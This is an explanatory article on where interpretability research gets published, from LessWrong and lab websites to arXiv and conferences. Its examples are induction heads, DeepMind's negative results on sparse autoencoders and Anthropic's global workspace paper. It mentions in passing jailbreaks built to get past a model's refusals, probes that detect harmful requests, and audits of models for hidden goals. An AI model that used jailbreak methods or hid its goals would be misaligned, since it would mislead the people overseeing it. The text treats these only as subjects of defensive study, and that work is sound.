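# Where to publish interpretability results: forum posts, lab web threads, arXiv, workshops and conferences

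## What an interpretability result is and what publishing has to do for it

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Researchers publish it mainly on discussion forums, on AI laboratories' websites, on the preprint server arXiv, at specialist workshops, and in the main programmes of conferences, along with a few journals. These venues differ greatly in their requirements and in how authors benefit from publishing there.

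A neural network turns an input into an output by doing simple arithmetic on a very large set of numbers. Training sets the network's parameters, and the network uses them to compute intermediate values, called activations, for each input. Anyone who has the model can inspect both. But nobody knows what they mean, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Training adjusts the network trillions of times to improve its answers, and nothing in that process selects for a result that people can understand. Nanda compares interpretability research to biology, which also studies complicated things that nobody designed.

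Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify which internal parts and computations produce a model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes it from two older lines of work: building models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees, and explaining why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems. They break the network into parts, hypothesise what each part does and then test the hypothesis. If the test fails, they have to change either the hypothesis or the way they divided up the network. The name also refers to a community that developed largely separately from the academics who already studied language models.

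### An example: the induction head

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention heads are components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers at Anthropic found heads that complete repeated patterns and named them induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

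The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the second head finds the position marked as following "cat" and copies its token, "sat", forward. This works for any two tokens, so the model has not simply memorised common word pairs.

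Researchers can test for this with random text, where ordinary knowledge of language is no help. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, took 50 random tokens $r_1,\dots,r_{50}$, repeated them as $r'_1,\dots,r'_{50}$, and scored each head $a$ by

$$S(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Each term is the head's attention from a token in the second copy to whichever token followed it in the first copy. The score is averaged over 1,000 random sequences and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

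So far the finding is narrow and well supported. Olsson and colleagues also proposed a much broader claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning if the term includes heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured it by comparing the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. Across 34 models, this ability appeared abruptly, early in training, during the same period as induction heads formed. They also disabled heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, to see the effect. They graded their evidence for the broader claim as strong and causal for the smallest models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. They published anyway, partly to establish a norm of reporting inconclusive evidence.

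Almost three years later, Yin and Steinhardt tested the bigger claim on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which compactly encode the task a prompt demonstrates. Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a new question. Disabling function vector heads badly hurt accuracy. Disabling induction heads that were not also strong function vector heads did little more damage than disabling random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. Much of the disagreement was due to the choice of measure, since induction heads did matter more for the older comparison of losses in all but the smaller models. Induction heads exist and do copy patterns, but they turned out to matter less for learning from examples than many people had thought. Readers of the 2022 article needed a way to tell those two claims apart and, later,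 a way to find the correction.

### Results of other shapes

Few findings are that large. Many are short observations, such as one component behaving oddly on one kind of prompt, presented with a plot and a few paragraphs of explanation. A negative result shows that something people expected did not happen. For example, an elaborate tool may have done no better than a simple one. A replication repeats a published experiment, often on new models, and may confirm the original finding or narrow its scope.

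A new method gives other researchers a procedure to use. In activation patching, the researcher runs a model on a corrupted prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the clean prompt, and measures how much this restores the right answer. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into many separate, hopefully meaningful features. A case study examines a single model in depth. Nanda analyzed a network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and found that it had learned an algorithm based on Fourier transforms, which nobody had built into it. A theory supplies a general account, such as the mathematical framework for decomposing transformers, the usual architecture of language models. That framework led Anthropic's researchers to induction heads.

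Tutorials and surveys contain little or no new evidence but save readers a lot of time. The LessWrong post *Induction heads—illustrated* builds one diagram of the mechanism step by step. Sharkey and 28 coauthors surveyed the field's open problems.

The smaller items on this list are the hardest to publish. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe replications, partial results and criticisms buried in chat servers, social media threads and private correspondence, where newcomers are unlikely to find them. They partly blame incentives, because checking a small part of somebody else's paper takes time and brings little prestige. Conferences have traditionally made this worse by selecting for novelty. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* invites "new and original research", and a careful replication is only partly original. But NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*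 announced the conference's first official track for reproducibility studies, and NeurIPS (2026) now lets authors label a main-track paper as a negative result, though with a high bar for significance.

### The five channels

A forum post is an article on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two sites where readers vote and comment in public. It can be as short as a paragraph or as long as a book chapter.

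A lab web thread is a series of research articles that a lab publishes on its own site. Anthropic published the induction heads article on its Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2022.

A preprint is a paper made public before peer review, or without it. In peer review, other researchers assess a paper, and an editor or chair uses their assessments to decide whether to accept it. Machine learning preprints nearly always appear on arXiv, where Olsson and colleagues posted the same article six months after it had appeared on Anthropic's site.

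A workshop is a one-day specialist meeting attached to a conference, with its own organisers and lighter review. Many are non-archival, meaning the workshop version does not count as the permanent record and the author can still publish the same work elsewhere. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) gives this as the reason the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomes work at any stage.

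A conference's main track is its full-paper programme, and the papers in it are archival. The most important conferences for interpretability are NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) are comparable venues.

### How machine learning publishes

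In most sciences, journal articles carry the most weight. Computer science has traditionally relied on conferences, and acceptance at a leading one carries more weight than publication in most journals. Some journal papers now gain visibility through conferences too. At its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS is presenting 88 papers already accepted by three journals.

Authors submit to a conference by a fixed deadline. Chairs may reject a paper without review, for instance because it exceeds the page limit, which is called desk rejection. The remaining papers go to reviewers, who are mostly unpaid volunteers or authors required to review in order to submit. Authors can respond to the reviews, and then the chairs decide. An author who misses the deadline or is rejected has to wait for the next conference, which is awkward in such a fast-moving field. In *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*,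 Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) put the useful life of much AI research at under seven months and complain that work is often out of date by the time it is presented.

Review at these conferences is usually double-blind: authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The NeurIPS paper template, for example, has "Anonymous Author(s)" in place of names. NeurIPS also requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential, so submitting a paper there does not publicly establish who had an idea first.

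Preprints fill that gap. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people, nearly all of them academics in AI and human-computer interaction. Nine described preprinting as a norm of their community, and several had switched from posting papers after a conference accepted them to posting them at submission. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how common the habit is, but the paper also cites a supporting estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. A preprint is normally an early public version of a paper that is also meant for publication elsewhere.

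### Five jobs

The channels are easier to compare once the purposes of publishing are separated. Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues (2004), in *Rethinking Scholarly Communication*, took over from earlier work a list of five functions that any system of scholarly communication has to perform. In plainer words, a publication does the following:

- It dates a claim, so that others can see who found something first (registration).
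- It gets the claim checked (certification).
- It brings the work to readers who could use it (awareness).
- It keeps the work findable and citable years later (archiving).
- It earns its authors credit towards jobs, grants and promotion (rewarding).

The printed journal combined nearly all of these jobs. The publisher recorded the day a manuscript arrived and organised the review. Readers learned of the work through publication, libraries kept the volumes, and hiring committees judged the work by the journal's name. Lorig (2026), in *Publishing Without Journals*, argues that combining these jobs made sense when printing and postage were the main constraints, but now makes everything as slow as the review.

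The different jobs of publishing have different requirements. Establishing a public date takes only a reliable server, but checking takes hours from people who understand the work, and putting a paper online does not secure those hours. arXiv was an early example. The 2003 article *Eprints and the Open Archives Initiative* credited it with transforming communication in parts of physics while providing "almost no certification". Lorig, who would like public comments to replace journal review, reports that only about 7% of the biology and medicine preprints posted in 2020 had received even one comment after about seven months. Interpretability has livelier forums than most of biology, so the figure may not carry over, but it is a reason not to assume that a public paper has been checked.

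Formal review also provides only limited checking. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) points out that conference reviewers have several weeks at most, and finding and properly demonstrating a deep flaw usually takes much longer. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network learns group operations, a topic from abstract algebra. A third paper later found both partly right and traced the conflict to differences in method that made the results impossible to compare.

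Informal channels are weakest at keeping work findable. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for mechanistic interpretability together with machine learning, they found 23 publications for 2024. They give several reasons why such searches are difficult, including that much of the field's work appeared on blogs and forums, which research databases do not cover. Someone doing a literature review can therefore miss a post that had thousands of readers in its first week.

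A venue has little control over credit, since employers and funders decide what to count. One person Zhou and colleagues interviewed had an adviser with a chemistry background who saw little value in preprints, whatever they contained.

The jobs can also conflict. Posting a preprint establishes a date for the result and gets it to readers while it is still current, but also makes it easy for reviewers to find out who wrote the paper. In a survey that Zhou and colleagues cite, over a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted to searching online for papers assigned to them. Waiting for the decision before posting keeps the review blind, but someone else may publish the result first.

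## Posting on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

A researcher with an established LessWrong account can publish a finding within minutes of finishing the draft. LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, the two sites share code and a database, and every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

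### Who may post

Anyone can sign up to LessWrong, but moderators review a new user's first submission before it goes live. After they approve the user, later posts normally appear without review. Under LessWrong's guidelines for first-time commenters, moderators may reject a comment that ignores the background a discussion assumes, or that makes a reasoning mistake covered in the Sequences, the site's founding essays. Rejected submissions go on a public list. When LessWrong introduced the list, its moderators explained that they were fallible and often disagreed with each other, and that users should be able to see if the moderators were making mistakes.

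Getting onto the Alignment Forum is harder. Non-members can submit posts, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* promises a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. The post goes up on LessWrong in the meantime and stays there whatever the decision. Alignment Forum members can also promote existing LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum.

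How someone becomes a member is less clear. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a person who had approved applications described three routes: writing LessWrong comments good enough for members to promote, doing alignment work that the approver already knows and respects, or attending certain events. According to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the process isn't public and probably misses people who qualify. One of the forum's founders replied that researchers had almost unanimously refused to join an open forum because they expected the discussion to be poor. On that view, restricted membership is most of what the site offers them. Nonmembers can still post publicly on LessWrong, but researchers who read only the Alignment Forum may never see those posts.

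### AI-written text

Moderators now spend much of their effort dealing with text written by language models. LessWrong bans first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. Under the policy LessWrong announced in 2026, established users may include it, but only inside a marked block that names the model. The rule covers text that a model wrote and a person revised, as well as text that a person wrote and a model substantially rewrote. It exempts code, light editing, and facts or arguments that the author found with a model's help but put into their own words. Software scores each post for signs of AI writing, and the site automatically rejects posts above a threshold, including those by established users.

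The moderators' main reason is that readers take a post as the author's testimony. Authors should be able to explain why they are so confident of a claim, and they may not be able to if they didn't write the sentence themselves.

Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, reported that in a sample of posts from 2026, the detection software, Pangram, flagged 74% of the 80 by new users and 6% of the 80 by established users. The figures for 2024 were 16% and 3%. To look for false alarms, Ruby also ran 1,226 passages written before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to fool the software, and it flagged none of them. That result is reassuring for people who write everything themselves, but it is weaker evidence about borderline cases, such as a post that the author dictated and a model then tidied up.

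Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, works roughly that way. He objected that the policy seemed to require AI labels on several widely read posts, and that readers would take the label as a sign of "slop". The moderators answered that all four posts he had linked were fine and that the detector scored them at zero. They count transcription followed by light editing as human writing, and an author who has used a model more heavily can ask them for an exception before publishing. They would not let authors vouch for their own text, because even experienced users had often misjudged theirs.

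### Votes and comments

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and users with more karma (a reputation score) can cast stronger votes. Votes largely decide how prominently the site shows a post and for how long. Moderators also "curate" a few posts, which brings them to a wider audience. For example, the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* includes narrations of every curated post and any other that reaches 125 karma.

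Any approved user can comment on LessWrong, and authors often reply. The Alignment Forum shows only comments that its members wrote or promoted, so the same post can have a much longer discussion on LessWrong.

A post may never get a comment from an expert, because nobody has promised one. On LessWrong, an update to an AI timelines forecast posted on 31 December 2025 had 147 points and 34 comments. *What drives LLM bail? A small Mech Interp study*, posted the same day, had 8 points and no comments.

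### The yearly review

LessWrong reassesses posts about a year later in an annual review, which it describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". The review runs mostly in December and January and covers posts from the previous calendar year, when the initial excitement has worn off. The review of 2024's posts opened on 1 December 2025, so DeepMind's 2025 posts, discussed below, come up for review in the winter of 2026–27.

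The announcement of that review, *Are we full of bullshit?*, sets out three stages. Users first cast preliminary votes, and a post needs at least two positive ones to continue. A month of discussion follows, in which people write reviews: comments on whether the post held up, what it changed for them, or what misunderstandings it caused. Posts with at least one review go to a final vote. Each voter has 500 points to spend, and stronger votes cost disproportionately more. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, strength 4 costs 10 and strength 9 costs 45, which fits the formula

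$$\text{cost}(n) = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

A voter can therefore back a few posts heavily, but only by giving up many weaker votes.

According to LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. Only 196, about 4% of the year's posts, received a review and a positive vote total. Ninety-four people wrote reviews, 363 voted, and the top 50 posts went into the site's "Best of" collection.

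The review is better at finding good posts than at exposing bad ones. One commenter on the announcement proposed an "anti-review" of posts that were popular and turned out to be wrong, since the existing process includes no attempt to falsify anything. Someone replied that anyone can compare a post's original votes with its review result, and that when the site features a post, a well-received critical review appears beside it. Another commenter pointed out that the first review of a post qualifies it for the final vote, so a critic may do better to keep quiet about a post nobody has reviewed.

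### DeepMind's informal updates

In April 2024 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind began posting collections of short write-ups called snippets. They took the idea from Anthropic's monthly updates. The team wrote the snippets for other interpretability researchers and covered small investigations, replications, negative results and early steps in larger projects. They thought the work was interesting but said it "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper".

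The second collection, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, appeared in March 2025. The team, like much of the field, had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without being able to check whether the features SAEs found were the ones the model used. So they picked a task that people might want done for its own sake and compared SAEs with the ordinary way of doing it.

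The task was to detect when a user asks a chat model for something harmful, even if the request comes with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past the model's refusals. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the model's activations separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The alternative was a probe limited to one or a few of the features a sparse autoencoder had found. The team expected linear probes to do well on familiar kinds of prompt. But they thought a linear probe might also learn accidental patterns in its training data, and that a few meaningful features would generalize better to unfamiliar prompts.

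They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and read its activations at layer 20. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. They added four jailbreaks and some prompts that quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the probes had not seen in training.

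The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit it and also handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

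Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lose information. The team also trained linear probes on the model's activations as rebuilt from the autoencoders' features. These probes scored about 0.001 lower than ordinary probes on the training prompts but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar ones. With further training on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039.

Sparse autoencoders did help the team find flaws in their data. A feature that responded to question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar accidental differences from the data, which also helped the linear probes. Smith and colleagues admit that this makes the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

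### What a paper would have left out

All of those numbers could have gone into a conference paper, but the post also contains much that would be discouraged in one. The team announced that they were moving away from basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They said how much each piece of evidence had changed their views. Their own result was "disheartening but not enough to pivot on", and they changed their plans only after several negative results from other groups. They also doubted the premise of the experiment, since they were no longer sure that a perfect sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

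Another snippet offered a method the team hadn't properly tested. Some autoencoder features are active on a large share of all text and are hard to interpret. The usual training penalty depends on how many features are active on average, so it doesn't distinguish between all of them firing rarely and a few firing constantly. The team added a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency. This removed most of the very frequent features and slightly reduced accuracy. But they had not tried the result on practical tasks, and they wondered whether they had only split bad features into smaller bad features. When a commenter called the penalty unprincipled, one of the researchers largely agreed and said they would have checked it further if they were continuing this work, but since they weren't, they thought it better to release the idea than not.

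### What followed the post

According to Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, the post had 117 points on LessWrong and 58 on the Alignment Forum, which counts votes separately. A moderator curated it and praised it for reporting negative results along with a well-calibrated change of mind.

Some of the comments were substantial. One reader argued that the test was unfair because a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled. The model might use a slightly different concept, which would be more interesting to find. The reader suggested testing instead whether sparse autoencoders could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse. Another commenter copied over a discussion from X and conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation needed to revise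 their views considerably, but argued that rough tools could still be useful, for instance to remove an unwanted cue when no labelled data isolates it. Someone else used the thread to promote an unrelated debating tool.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a parallel project published at ICML, reached a similar conclusion after comparing autoencoder probes with strong baselines on many datasets. The two projects weren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda were coauthors of both. This one had also started on the forum, with a post several months earlier that was more favourable to sparse autoencoders. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described their results as "now substantially more negative". They wrote that they had repeatedly been misled by promising results, and that the advantage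 disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a better baseline. The first post had given readers early access to a partial result that was too optimistic.

### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would now choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well and that suit its skills. It would judge progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems, and it called on other researchers to do the same. A companion post discussed which problems to work on. Both posts are arguments about priorities, and such arguments seldom fit the form of a research paper.

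Nanda presented the posts in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the following day, and responses came quickly. A long comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* criticized the habit of asking how research will be useful before doing it. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before developing them. Much of the comment was directed at other parts of the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by yogesh, objected that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

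*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda. It associates the philosopher David Chalmers, among others, with the agenda, so the entry is better evidence that the label became popular than that many researchers changed their work.

### Weaknesses and the replies to them

DeepMind's posts had an advantage because many readers already knew the team. How much this mattered is hard to say, because the negative-results post was also long and detailed and addressed a method that many readers were using. Good work by less prominent people can go unnoticed. In the comments on the negative-results post, a researcher linked to a LessWrong post from a 2023 training programme that had compared several simple ways of finding directions in a model's activations. Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of another had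 worked very well, both for classifying text and for steering the model. The commenter thought in hindsight that the results should have had more attention. Apart from the post, they had appeared only as one figure in a much larger paper.

Whether a neglected forum post gets attention later largely depends on someone remembering it. The post stays public, its author can bring it up when the subject returns, as happened here, and any eligible voter can nominate it for the yearly review.

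To address the forums' absence from literature searches, LessWrong includes hidden author and title fields in its pages, the kind Google Scholar reads. On a pseudonymous post, the author field holds only the pseudonym. Authors who want their work to be easy to find and cite can also turn the post into a preprint.

Finally, no one is required to check a post's results. Moderators screen for quality and AI-written text, but they don't rerun experiments. The negative-results post had eight authors and a moderator's recommendation, yet it still contains two "TODO" notes where the authors meant to add references. Those are harmless, but a mistake in the analysis could go unnoticed in the same way. The usual defence is that commenters chose to read the work and know the subject, and that everyone can see their criticism and the authors' replies. Authors can also say which parts they haven't checked,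 as Smith and colleagues did with their new penalty.

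## Articles on a laboratory's own site

A lab decides for itself what appears on its own website and when. No moderator screens the articles, and readers can't vote them down. The best-known series in interpretability is Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which took its format from Distill, a peer-reviewed journal.

### Distill and its standard

Distill formally launched in 2017 as an online machine learning journal. Its founders believed that explanations, visualisations and interactive articles were valuable science but earned researchers little credit, and that a real journal could change that. The articles were web pages with diagrams that readers could manipulate. Some linked to notebooks that let readers rerun the code behind a diagram in their browser. Distill (2018) reported that over 6,000 people had opened a notebook, about 3% of the readers of those articles.

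Distill's reviewers used a worksheet to give each submission eleven scores from 1 to 5. Five were for communication, including structure, diagrams and readability. Others covered how well the evidence supported the claims and how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results. A better explanation of a known result counted as a contribution, and authors could speculate as long as they said so. The reviews were held on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where readers could follow the exchange and later suggest corrections.

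Few researchers had the design skills to meet this standard alone, so the editors, who were volunteers with research jobs, helped them. This could take 20 to 80 hours per article. By August 2018 Distill had published only 12 papers, though these averaged 23 citations each. The editors also worried that their expectations encouraged authors to delay publishing early results.

In 2020 Distill tried a lighter format called a thread, a series of short articles on a narrow topic with expert criticism and an open chat channel. The Circuits thread began that March with *Zoom In* (2020), which argued that researchers could find meaningful algorithms by studying the connections between neurons. The thread's contributors examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons. A typical article covered one family of neurons, such as those that detect curves, an unusually small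 topic for a machine learning paper. Distill labelled the thread's contents "early stage exploratory research". Authors already in the thread decided whether to include a new article, and if they disagreed, an uninvolved editor made the decision.

### Why Distill stopped

In July 2021 Distill announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. The editors were burnt out, and Distill (2021) blamed much of this on the journal format. An editor who had spent 50 hours improving an article then had to accept or reject it. That much help often deserved coauthorship, but a coauthor could hardly judge the article independently.

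Distill's editors also wrote a fair share of its articles, because few other people wanted to do this kind of work. Some critics saw this as a form of corruption, and Distill held back several editors' articles that it thought readers would value. Self-publication avoids this criticism, since nobody expects an author's own website to be impartial, but it doesn't provide independent judgement of the work.

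The editors had also stopped believing that a journal brought unconventional work much credit. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones discounted unconventional work even when a journal had published it. They now expected most authors to publish their own work after asking colleagues for comments. Authors have a strong reason to organise such a review quickly, and colleagues tend to concentrate on helping. This describes informal review reasonably well for authors with knowledgeable colleagues, but it is less useful to a newcomer who has none.

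The journal Distill gave coauthors from different institutions a neutral place to publish, which was harder to replace than its other functions. An article on one organisation's blog might seem to belong mainly to that organisation. The editors recommended one-off websites instead, like those the researcher David Ha and collaborators had made with Distill's free template.

### Anthropic's thread

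Chris Olah, who helped draft Distill's hiatus announcement, became a regular author on Anthropic's new *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which published its first major paper in December 2021. The thread cites the Circuits thread as its inspiration and explains that its authors would previously have submitted to Distill. They cite Ha's websites as their model, but they collect their articles on a site for their own team's research, which is not a neutral venue as Distill was.

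The Transformer Circuits Thread carries full papers, shorter notes on one method or toy model, descriptions of research tools, and links to work on Anthropic's alignment site. It also carries Circuits Updates, which are collections of small results. RSS Parrot's automated copy of the site's feed lists 19 items for 2025, seven of them updates. The updates come out irregularly, and the next one after November 2025 was the May 2026 issue.

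Each update opens with a disclaimer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) asked readers to treat the results like those of a colleague presenting "some thoughts or preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting", not as a mature paper. Some items were early parts of larger projects, and others were too minor to become papers. The disclaimer had the same wording three years later. An earlier version, on the *Transformer Circuit Videos* page of 2021, compared the team's recordings to talks at a research group meeting and warned that errors were very possible.

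The notes can still be useful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the April issue, the team explained how it had changed its training of sparse autoencoders since its 2023 paper on them. The autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations $x$ as $\hat{x}$ from a set of features, and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the vector it adds to the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Previously the team had fixed the length of every $d_i$ at one. Now the lengths could vary, but they counted towards the penalty, so the autoencoder could not avoid the penalty by pairing tiny activations with long vectors. The team thought this was its most important change. Fewer than 1% of features ended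 up permanently inactive. The team acknowledged that a lower training loss was not the ultimate goal. It had not tested every choice separately and suspected that some were unnecessary. A conference reviewer would probably have wanted those tests before accepting the recipe, but other groups training autoencoders could use it straight away.

The same issue contained job openings, an essay on what interpretability researchers could learn from a discredited theory of heat, and a partly tested idea that the team invited others to pursue. The team also summarised papers from groups outside Anthropic, which helps readers discover that work.

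The team also uses the updates to announce plans that would not fit naturally in a conference programme, as DeepMind's team has done on the forums. In the April 2024 issue, Anthropic announced a small working group to look for model architectures that are easier to interpret. The team thought that work on architecture now might save interpretability researchers a lot of effort later.

### Who checks the articles

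Recent notes name an internal editor. In the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson edited a note on why a jailbreak failed, and in the July issue Jermyn edited a note by Olah. In the May 2026 issue, Harish Kamath edited a note coauthored by Nick Turner, and in June they swapped roles. Editors like these know the subject and can ask for the code, but they work with the authors every day and share their assumptions.

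The thread also includes comments on some papers, from outsiders and from the authors. Some come from people who reviewed an early draft. Others arrive well after publication, when few readers would notice them, so the May 2023 update included a digest of recent ones. However, commenting is voluntary, and Anthropic decides what to publish.

The most ambitious use of outside comment so far came with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 6 July. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its processing in separate, unconscious systems, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something that works in a similar way, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

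The evidence depends on a new tool, the Jacobian lens. At each layer, a model represents each token of text as a vector, $h$. The lens estimates which words the model would become more likely to produce, immediately or later, if that vector changed slightly. For layer $\ell$ it computes

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

$J_\ell$ is the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change at position $t$ on the final layer at the same or a later position. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging filters out effects specific to one prompt and leaves what the model is generally disposed to output.

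In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens's "Spanish" direction with "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, but it still continued it in Spanish. The researchers concluded that reporting and flexible reasoning use these representations, while much routine processing does not.

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, discussed the work with Lindsey over several rounds in May and June. In their draft, they objected that the paper had not shown ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They also thought the workspace's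 capacity looked too large, at about 25 concepts compared with three or four in human working memory. Anthropic then added analyses in which the model's later layers, given ambiguous evidence, settled quickly on one interpretation, and the 25 concepts formed only about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache left their original objections in the text and marked what they had added in response to the new results.

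Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind received an advance draft and tried to replicate the work with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the core claims, but the effects were often weaker and several experiments went less well. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the replicators made errors or because Qwen was less capable.

The test of two-step factual questions gave ambiguous results. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first represent France and then Paris. In Claude's middle layers, replacing the intermediate idea changed the output more effectively than replacing the answer, which suggests that the model takes the intermediate step. In Qwen, replacing the answer always worked better. Nanda suspected that the questions were too easy and that Qwen represented pairs such as France and Paris too similarly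 for the test to separate them.

Nanda was convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens partly reads it, but was less sure of the finer details and offered no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. Few conference papers receive such detailed criticism before publication, or an independent replication alongside it. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could block publication. Dehaene and Naccache were also commenting on a paper inspired by their own theory, though that made them well placed to see where the comparison failed.

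### Citation and copies on arXiv

Distill gave every article a DOI (a permanent identifier) and a ready-made citation. The author list for a whole thread could grow as new articles appeared. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* describes an independent copy at the Internet Archive.

People who cite papers from Anthropic's thread commonly put the thread's name where a journal's name would go. For example, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which Goodfire published on its own site, cites Anthropic's March 2025 methods paper with all 27 authors, the year, "Transformer Circuits Thread" and a link.

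Anthropic has also put some of the papers on arXiv. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* appeared on the thread on 2 April 2026 and on arXiv the same month, whereas the induction heads paper took six months to reach arXiv. Dehaene and colleagues cite the arXiv version of *Emotion Concepts*. Distill had avoided this arrangement because it did not want people to see its articles as blog posts accompanying a preprint.

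### What the format allows

The workspace paper is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short book, and has at least 88 figures. It introduces a method, compares the findings with several theories of consciousness, audits models for hidden goals, and proposes a new training technique. At a conference, this would probably have become several papers, each of which might have had to argue for the method again. The article on the lab's site keeps the whole argument together and discusses its limits at length. For instance, the lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its word lists make no sense even to the researchers.

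Readers can also explore the data in an interactive figure that shows the lens's top words at every layer and position of a prompt, so they aren't limited to examples the authors picked. The authors still chose the prompts, but Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring models' internals, also offers readouts from open models. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison was delighted that two of Anthropic's 2025 papers were web pages instead of PDFs, with linkable sections and interactive diagrams.

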